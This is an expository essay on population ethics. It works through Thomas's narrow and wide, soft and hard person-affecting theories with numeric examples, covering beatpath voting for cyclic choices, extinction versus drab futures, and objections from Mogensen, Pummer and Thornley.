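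| View | Creating the three in Mixed Addition | Creating the two in Costly Addition | Creating Eve′ at 10 instead of Eve at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow soft | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow hard | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wide hard | 0 | −1 | 9 |
| Wide soft | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The two soft formulas also differ in a way unrelated to non-identity, though Thomas does not discuss it. Suppose the first option is for Adam to exist alone at 10, and the second is for him to exist at 13 alongside Eve at 10 and Abel at −5. The narrow soft view first adds Adam's gain of 3 to Abel's −5, which gives −2. Eve's life then cancels this deficit, so either option is permissible. The wide soft view first adds Eve's 10 to Abel's −5, which gives 5. Together their lives give no reason against the second option, so Adam's gain makes it required.

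McMahan challenges the narrow views with an example. Suppose we can create someone who will live happily to 80, someone else who will live equally happily to 60, or nobody. In either life, the good more than cancels the bad. If good things had only canceling weight, the extra twenty years would have nothing left to cancel and should make no difference. Yet it seems that if we create anyone, it should be the person who will live to 80. McMahan concludes that the good in a new life gives us some reason to create it, though perhaps a weaker reason than we have to benefit someone who exists anyway.

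Wide views agree about the choice between the two lives, but they leave open the earlier puzzle of how one good life can give us more reason than another if neither gives us any. Jonathan Glover observed that a policy of picking the best apples does not commit us to picking as many as possible. McMahan replies that if we had no reason to pick apples, we would have no reason to pick better ones. The wide formulas follow Glover's pattern by giving full weight to S and no requiring weight to a positive E. They show that the pattern is coherent enough to state precisely, but they do not explain it.

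The Supervenience Theorem extends all four formulas to risky choices, with expected totals replacing totals. Thomas classifies people as necessary or contingent separately in each state. In the wide views, *m* and *n* become expected numbers of people, and the averages become expected total welfare divided by expected number of people.

### Verdicts that run in a circle

When there are more than two options, we can't always work out what to do from verdicts about each pair. Thomas illustrates this with a version of Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox.

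| | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 100 | does not exist | does not exist |
| Act 2 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Act 3 | 95 | 125 | 125 |

On the narrow hard view, we ought to choose Act 2 over Act 1 with strength 5, because it is better for Adam and the two people it adds have good lives. We ought to choose Act 3 over Act 2 with strength 30, because the same people exist in both and their total welfare rises from 315 to 345. But we ought to choose Act 1 over Act 3 with strength 5, because Adam would lose 5 units and good new lives cannot offset that loss. So for each act, there is another that we ought to choose over it. The wide hard view gives the same three strengths, since nobody here replaces anybody else.

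We could avoid the circle by denying that we ought to choose Act 2 over Act 1. Thomas mentions a theory that does this by saying we are never required to create extra people, however good their lives would be and however much they would benefit those who exist anyway. That seems a lot to accept just to avoid a circle. Thomas instead accepts the circle, but doesn't conclude that "better than" is circular, because the verdicts are about what we ought to choose, not which outcome is better.

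Elections can produce similar circles. Even if every voter has a consistent ranking, one majority may prefer x to y, another y to z, and a third z to x. Thomas treats the strength of the reasons for choosing one option over another like the size of a majority, and borrows Markus Schulze's beatpath voting method. Organizations such as Debian and the Wikimedia Foundation have used this method for their internal votes, according to Schulze's *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018).

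To apply beatpath, we look for chains of options in which we ought to choose each option over the one before. A chain is as strong as its weakest step. Option A is beatpath-better than option B if the strongest chain from B to A is stronger than any chain from A to B. An option is permissible if nothing is beatpath-better than it.

On the hard views, the chain from Act 2 to Act 3 has strength 30. The only chain back goes through Act 1 and has strength 5, so Act 3 is beatpath-better than Act 2, which is therefore impermissible. The step from Act 3 to Act 1 has strength 5. The chain from Act 1 through Act 2 to Act 3 has steps of 5 and 30, so it also has strength 5. Neither is beatpath-better than the other, and both are permissible. (Thomas's diagram of a circle like this one labels the strongest step 10, but the formula gives 30 for these numbers. The verdict is the same.)

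Act 1 and Act 3 are both permissible only because of an exact tie. If Adam had 106 under Act 2, the first step would have strength 6, and only Act 3 would be permissible. If Adam had 104, only Act 1 would be permissible. So a small change to Act 2, which is itself impermissible, determines whether we must create Eve and Cain or must not create them.

Thomas does not work through Mere Addition on the soft views, but we can apply his formulas to it. The first two strengths are still 5 and 30. The third is 5 offset by −250, which is 0, because the good lives of Eve and Cain cancel the objection based on Adam's loss. The chain from Act 1 through Act 2 to Act 3 has strength 5, and nothing leads back, so there is no longer a circle and only Act 3 is permissible. If Act 2 were unavailable, however, either Act 1 or Act 3 would be permissible.

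A critic could object to this. In a choice between two options, a soft view never requires necessary people to accept a loss so that others can have good lives. Here it does, because of an option that is itself impermissible. The reason for moving from Act 1 to Act 2 was Adam's gain of 5 units, but the chain ends with him 5 units worse off than at the start. If Adam represents the present generation, the mere possibility of a future that benefits everyone could oblige us to bring about a different one that leaves us worse off.

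A defender can give a reason for each step. If we choose Act 1, Adam could have been better off, and if we choose Act 2, Eve and Cain could each have gained 20 units while Adam lost 10. Act 3 is also the only option that we are never required to abandon in a pairwise comparison. This explains why the theory selects Act 3, but someone who likes the soft view because it is permissive may still feel that a permission has disappeared for no good reason. The hard views have the opposite problem, because they forbid Act 3 when Act 1 is the only alternative but permit it once we add Act 2.

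### Why beatpath?

Beatpath has several attractive features. It always permits at least one option, provided there are finitely many options and we can compare the strengths of all the reasons involved. It permits any option that isn't ruled out in a pairwise comparison. And if we ought to choose one option over each of the others (a Condorcet winner), it permits only that option. Beatpath therefore permits only Act 2 in Ross's case, where the Harm Minimization View went wrong.

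Herlitz (2020), in *Non-transitive better than relations and rational choice*, argues more generally that when compelling principles produce intransitive verdicts, we should revise our decision method rather than the principles. But several methods are available. One, which Thomas traces to Schwartz and finds in work by Ross and Herlitz, ignores the strengths of reasons. It rules out an option only if a chain leads from it to some other option and no chain leads back.

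In Mere Addition on the hard views, Schwartz's method permits all three acts, because each lies on the circle. Suppose we add a fourth option, in which Adam exists alone at 99. This is plainly worse than Act 1, where Adam exists alone at 100. But we ought to choose the new option over Act 3, where Adam has only 95, so a chain leads from Act 1 through Acts 2 and 3 to the new option. Schwartz's method therefore permits it. If we keep adding slightly worse versions of all three acts, the method eventually permits an outcome in which Adam is a million units worse off.

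Beatpath avoids this by comparing the strengths of the chains. The chain from Act 1 to the new option has strength 4, because its last step benefits Adam by only 4 units. The chain back through Acts 2 and 3 to Act 1 has strength 5, so Act 1 is beatpath-better than the new option. Thomas grants that Schwartz's method has an advantage when we make several choices in sequence, because it is compatible with reasoning backward from the last choice. But it permits a needless loss to Adam when every option is available at once, which seems a decisive objection.

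Vong (2018), in *Making Non-Transitive Betterness Behave*, does take strengths into account. Vong's rule scores each option by adding up the reasons for choosing each alternative over it, counting reasons in the option's favor as negative. We then choose the option with the lowest score. Suppose we can create nobody, create Eve at welfare level 10, or create Eve at 20. Creating nobody scores 0, because there is no reason for or against creating Eve at either level. Creating Eve at 10 scores 10, and creating her at 20 scores −10. The rule therefore requires us to create Eve at 20, merely because we could have created her with a less good life. Beatpath rules out only creating her at 10, as a supporter of the Asymmetry should want.

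Vong's rule is also sensitive to trivial differences between options. Suppose three options form a circle in which every reason has strength 10. Each option scores 0, so all three are permissible. If we duplicate one of them, say by adding a version in which the agent twitches her nose, the option that beats the duplicated one has two victories and one defeat, so it scores −10 and becomes the only permissible choice. Beatpath still permits every option, and Schulze proves that the voting method has this "independence of clones" in general.

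None of this makes beatpath the only reasonable choice. *Split Cycle* (2020), a paper on voting theory, shows that beatpath violates a condition called immunity to spoilers, which limits how far a losing candidate can affect who wins. Thomas says a full defense of beatpath is beyond the scope of the working paper, and recommends looking into other voting methods too.

The journal version of Thomas's paper omits some of this material on cyclic choice and hard views, but the problem with the soft view remains. Campbell and Kaczmarek object to the published theory with the case of George and Jane, which has the same structure as Mere Addition on the narrow soft formula. Their case is more troubling than Mere Addition because George loses so much more.

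## Do these theories favor preventing extinction or preventing bad lives?

Thomas tests the four theories on a choice between three policies. A great future contains a huge number of lives, say 10^20, all well worth living. A drab future contains as many lives, but on average they are barely worth living. An extinct future contains no future lives. Option A keeps the status quo, which will probably lead to a great future but carries small, equal risks of a drab one and an extinct one. Option B replaces the extinct future with a great one but leaves present people somewhat worse off. Option C replaces the drab future with a great one and leaves present people worse off by the same amount.

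Thomas assumes that B and C have the same expected total welfare, and that Totalism would permit either and forbid A. C would replace everyone in the drab future with different people. The drab future also contains both good and bad lives, and the expected misery in the bad lives exceeds the loss to present people.

Given all this, both soft views permit B and C, both hard views require C, and all four views reject A.

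### The verdicts in numbers

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Thomas. Suppose the drab and extinct futures each have a 1% chance under A. A great future has 1,000 lives at welfare level 10. A drab one has 900 lives at 1 and 100 lives at −9, so its total welfare is zero, which makes B and C equal in expected total welfare. Under either B or C, present people lose a total of 5 units.

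| | 98% chance | 1% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | great | extinct | drab |
| B (costs 5) | great | great | drab |
| C (costs 5) | great | extinct | great |

The next table shows how strong the reasons are for choosing the first option named over the second. A negative number means we ought to choose the second.

| View | B over A | C over A | C over B | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
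| Narrow soft | 0 | 4 | 0 | B and C |
| Narrow hard | −5 | 4 | 0 | C |
| Wide hard | −5 | 95 | 50 | C |
| Wide soft | 0 | 95 | 0 | B and C |

Compared with A, option B adds a 1% chance of 10,000 units of good new welfare, or 100 units in expectation. On the soft views, this gain cancels the loss of 5 units to present people. On the hard views, nothing can cancel that loss, so we ought to choose A over B.

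Option C also gains 100 units in expectation, but most of this gain doesn't count on the narrow views because it goes to different people. Only the misery that C prevents counts, which is 1% of 900, or 9 units. Subtracting the 5 units lost by choosing C leaves 4. If C instead improved the lives of the same people who would have lived in the drab future, the whole gain would count on the narrow views, leaving 95. On the wide views, the result is 95 in either case.

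The comparison between C and B is less obvious. C prevents 9 units of misery that B does not, but B keeps the drab future's 9 units of good welfare. On the narrow views, these cancel. On the wide views, B adds 20 people in expectation, ten from the great future and ten from the drab one, with an average welfare of 5. C adds ten people with an average of 10. Matching C's ten people with ten of B's gives C an advantage of 50 units. B's other ten people have 50 units in total, which cancels C's advantage on the wide soft view but not on the wide hard view.

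The narrow hard view would permit either B or C if they were the only options. When A is available too, we ought to choose A over B and C over A, so beatpath leaves only C permissible.

### How much misery does the drab future contain?

The case for C on the narrow views depends on the bad lives. Suppose the drab future's good lives total 300 units and its bad lives total −300, instead of 900 and −900. C then prevents only 3 units of expected misery and requires a sacrifice of 5. On the narrow soft view, the good lives that C creates cancel the remaining deficit of 2, so all three options are permissible. The narrow hard view requires A. The wide views reject A as strongly as before, because they depend on the average quality of the drab lives, which is still zero.

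Thomas defends the assumption about misery on the grounds that a drab future could contain vastly more bad lives than there are people alive today, even if bad lives were a tiny proportion of the total. The proportion needed to justify a sacrifice depends on the probabilities. Suppose eight billion people each give up one unit to prevent a 1% chance of a drab future with 10^20 inhabitants. The expected misery prevented exceeds the sacrifice if more than one life in 125 million is at −1. If the sacrifice removes only a one-in-a-billion chance of the drab future, about 8% of the lives would have to be that bad. So on a narrow view, the importance of improving the future can depend on an empirical guess about how common misery will be.

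The answer also depends on which bad lives good lives can offset under the narrow hard view. Thomas tentatively rejects an alternative where good lives offset only the bad lives under the same option. On that alternative, the drab future's 900 units of good would cancel its 900 units of misery. C would then prevent nothing that counts, and the narrow hard view would require A even with the original numbers. I think Thomas is right to reject this alternative, since the happy people in the drab future do little to justify its misery when we could have had a future with happy people and no misery. But someone who accepts a hard view because present people come first may not find the alternative absurd.

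In a talk on the paper, Thomas concluded from cases like these that many views will require the current generation to make sacrifices to improve future lives in particular ways, and that a great many will support "reducing the number and severity of bad future lives." He finds it especially surprising that the narrow soft view rules out A, because that view is intuitively the most permissive of the four.

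This conclusion does not extend to causing extinction in order to prevent misery. Suppose we could give up the same 5 units to replace the drab future with extinction. That would prevent 9 units of expected misery but also forgo 9 units of good welfare. The narrow soft view permits this but does not require it, and the other three views forbid it.

The verdict changes if the future we would save is bad on balance. Suppose its good lives total 1,000 units and its bad lives −2,000. Preventing extinction then adds 10 units of expected net misery as well as giving up 5, and all four views require choosing A over B with strength 15. Thomas considers only the welfare of people, which makes it easier to be optimistic about the future. Mogensen (2023) notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that doubts about the value of human survival arise especially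 among people concerned about animals. The United States produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007, and observers disagree about whether such lives are worth living.

### When extinction kills people alive now

The three-policy case leaves out the most familiar objection to extinction, which is that it could kill everyone alive. Suppose extinction would make present people 1,000 units worse off. Removing a 1% risk of it is then worth 10 units to them, twice the sacrifice B requires. All four views now favor B over A with strength 5.

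On both narrow views, we also ought to choose B over C, since C leaves present people exposed to extinction. B is therefore the only permissible option. The wide hard view still requires C, because the gain in average quality outweighs the benefit to present people, and the wide soft view permits B or C. Thomas writes that it would be difficult to adjust the original case so that any of the theories required B. Adding the deaths of present people makes the narrow views require B, but the reason for choosing it then does not depend on the future people it would bring into existence.

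A complication arises if some lives in the great future are bad. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 lives are at −20 and the rest are at 10. The narrow soft view subtracts the 10 units of expected misery from the 5 units that present people gain, which leaves −5, and the good future lives cancel this deficit. So the view merely permits us to save the present generation, even though the future that follows would be very good overall. The other three views still require B over A.

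At a realistic scale this is a serious problem. If one life in a billion were bad, a future of 10^20 people would contain a hundred billion bad lives, easily enough to outweigh the interests of eight billion present people. The problem looks simple to fix, though, by letting good future lives cancel future misery first and using only what is left over to cancel losses to present people. The benefit to the present generation would then remain.

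Mogensen raises a more general worry of this kind, about which outcomes are better rather than what we ought to choose. It begins with a reply to critics who think that the Asymmetry, like the Harm Minimization View, makes extinction desirable. Their argument, Mogensen points out, assumes that adding something bad and something neutral must make things worse. Consider three outcomes:

| | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
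|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5 | does not exist | does not exist |
| Modest lives | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed lives | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Mixed lives is plausibly better than Modest lives, since Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. If adding good lives is neutral, Alone is not better than Modest lives. So Alone cannot be better than Mixed lives either, even though Mixed lives adds a bad life.

The same reasoning can count against survival. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In A, Afryea exists alone with welfare 5. In B, Afryea has 6 and Beom-seok has 1. In C, both have 5. C is better than B because its welfare is equally distributed and its total is higher. But C differs from A only by adding a good life, so on the neutral view C is not better than A. B is therefore not better than A either, although Afryea gains a unit and Beom-seok has a good life. This means that good new lives can cancel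 out benefits as well as harms. Mogensen concludes that even if there is a reason to favor human survival other than future welfare, the neutrality of future lives might cancel that too.

Thomas's theories avoid this result in a choice between two options. All four require choosing the middle outcome over the first, with strength 1, because Afryea benefits and nobody is harmed. They can do so because "ought to choose over" need not be transitive, whereas Mogensen's argument relies on the transitivity of "better than". Thomas also suggests that if we want a theory of value as well as a theory of what we ought to do, a leading contender is that the value of outcomes tracks total welfare. Losing a great future would then be an enormous loss of value, but we would not always have a duty to prevent it, so this answer to Mogensen leaves a wide gap between what is best and what we must do.

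### Counting suffering within lives

Pummer accepts that gap and holds that the value of an outcome never by itself gives us a duty to bring it about. On this view, duties come from objections to an act from a particular person's point of view. Pummer also weighs the suffering and the happiness within each life separately, whereas Thomas's theories depend only on overall welfare.

Suppose Amy would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. On Thomas's theories, her life is simply a good one. On Pummer's view, her suffering is a reason against creating her, but her happiness permits us to create her anyway. This difference matters if we could instead create Bobby, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering. On Pummer's view, Amy's happiness doesn't permit us to choose her over Bobby, because he would be just as happy, so we may create Bobby or nobody, but not Amy.

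On this view, even the good lives in the drab future presumably contain more suffering than lives in a great future, so there is a moral reason to replace them even if very few are bad on balance. In the variation where the bad lives total only −300, Thomas's narrow soft view permits A. Pummer's view might not, because Pummer leaves open how to weigh such reasons against the interests of existing people.

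Differences in happiness alone are harder for the view to handle. If Amy would have 40 happy years and Bobby 60, and neither would suffer, Pummer permits creating either. Pummer argues that the intuition that we must create Bobby is unreliable, because we can hardly imagine a life without any boredom or frustration. But if each would also have six months of suffering, creating Amy is wrong. Bobby's extra happiness partly "silences" the reason against creating him, meaning that it weakens that reason rather than merely overriding it, so the reason against creating Amy is stronger. It seems to follow, oddly, that adding a pinprick of suffering to both lives could make a permissible choice wrong.

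Pummer holds that the happiness of possible future people creates no moral pressure to ensure that they exist. There may be other reasons to prevent extinction, and his view does support tackling climate change and avoiding forms of civilizational collapse. Happy lives also justify miserable ones less easily on his view than on Thomas's theories. Pummer suspects that creating billions of very happy people could justify creating someone who suffers for 60 years as a side effect, but doubts that any number of *marginally* happy people could. On Thomas's theories, enough marginal happiness always cancels the misery. The two approaches could therefore have different implications for whether we may save humanity if future people would be only marginally happy and some would be miserable.

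### A lottery for future people

The soft and hard views may also disagree about long shots. In Pummer's Future People Lottery, we can either save 100 existing people for certain or use the same resources for a one-in-a-billion chance that 10^20 happy people will exist in the far future. Thomas's soft views permit the gamble, because the 100 billion expected happy lives easily cancel the loss of 100 existing ones. If all the lives are about equally good, the gamble remains permissible until the chance of success falls to one in 10^18. The hard views require us to save the 100 existing people.

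Pummer grants that permitting the gamble would be counterintuitive, but does not accept that we must measure the strength of a permission by multiplying probability by total happiness. Pummer finds it plausible that we would be permitted to let the 100 die if the gamble were very likely to succeed.

Thomas's supervenience principles make this combination hard to maintain. Imagine the gamble as a draw from a billion tickets, one of which would bring all 10^20 people into existence. Now divide those people into a billion groups of 100 billion, and give each group a different winning ticket. Each person still has a one-in-a-billion chance of existing, so Personwise Supervenience requires the same verdict. But now one group of 100 billion happy people is certain to exist, and by Statewise Supervenience it doesn't matter which group. So if we may let 100 people die to create 100 billion happy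 people for certain, we may also let them die to take the original gamble.

To permit the first and forbid the second, we would have to reject one of the principles, most naturally Personwise Supervenience. A critic could say that a near certainty of achieving nothing matters in itself, even if no individual's prospects are any worse. Alternatively, we could adopt a hard view and forbid both. That would protect the 100, but it would also forbid small sacrifices that would make a great future certain.

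### Are the alternatives any less demanding?

Much of the appeal of these theories is that they never require us to sacrifice existing people for the sake of additional happy ones. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, argues that this advantage is largely illusory. (Person-affecting views, in Thornley's sense, are those on which the importance of a person's welfare depends on whether they exist now, or would exist whatever we chose. All four of Thomas's theories are among them.)

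The paper opens with a choice about where to donate $4,500. One charity would save a child from malaria, adding 70 years of good life. The other would raise the chance that humanity survives the century by one in 10^16. If survival means 10^17 future lives of 70 years each, the second donation adds 700 years in expectation. Thomas's hard views favor the first charity, and the soft views permit either. Benefits to people already alive add little to the case for the second donation, which would save less than a millionth of one of their lives in expectation.

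Thornley then imagines that we can divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body, producing two people, Lefty and Righty, each with all her memories and character traits. Anna's life will have a welfare of 80 without the operation. If she has it, she will have 70 before the split, and Lefty and Righty will each have 100 afterward. If Lefty and Righty count as additional people, the operation is impermissible on Thomas's hard views, because Anna loses 10, and merely permissible on the soft views. But the operation seems better for Anna, since she is connected to both of them in every way that matters in survival.

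Counting Lefty and Righty at half weight each doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Anna has 10 before the split, and Lefty and Righty have 60 each after it. At half weight, the total is 70, less than the 80 she would have without splitting. Yet a split that gave Lefty 90 and Righty 10 would seem better for Anna than not splitting, since she would be better off with Lefty alone and Righty's good life could hardly make things worse for her. Giving them 60 each seems better still.

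The remaining possibility is to give their welfare full weight. But suppose humans reproduced by splitting every 70 years, and 10^17 good lives could result. If we add up welfare and maximize its expected value, the present generation must accept lives barely worth living to raise the chance of that future by as little as about eight in a hundred million. (Thornley's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Thornley finds this about as implausible as Totalism's demand that we make the same sacrifice for ordinary descendants.

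A defender can reply that the sacrifice is a good bet for the people who make it, because the future lives would be continuous with their own. Thornley still finds the verdict implausible because the sacrifice is huge and the chance of success tiny, whoever would benefit. If so, the example is mainly a problem for people who adopted the Asymmetry to avoid having to make large sacrifices for a tiny chance of success. Thomas's theories already agree with Totalism when the same people will exist whatever we do, and they can require large sacrifices to prevent future misery. The fission cases do little to weaken the complaint-based motive for these theories, but they show that the theories need a better account of who counts as an additional person.

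Thornley reports another objection. Suppose everyone alive will have a wonderful life whatever happens, but there will be no future generations unless someone endures the small pain of a scratched finger. Enduring the scratch is wrong on the hard views, however many wonderful lives depend on it, and optional on the soft views. Thomas can reply that considerations other than welfare, such as the value of humanity's continuing, might require the scratch. Defenders of any of the four theories can give this reply, but on a hard view those considerations must override a duty to let humanity end, while on a soft view they only have to settle a choice that the theory leaves open.
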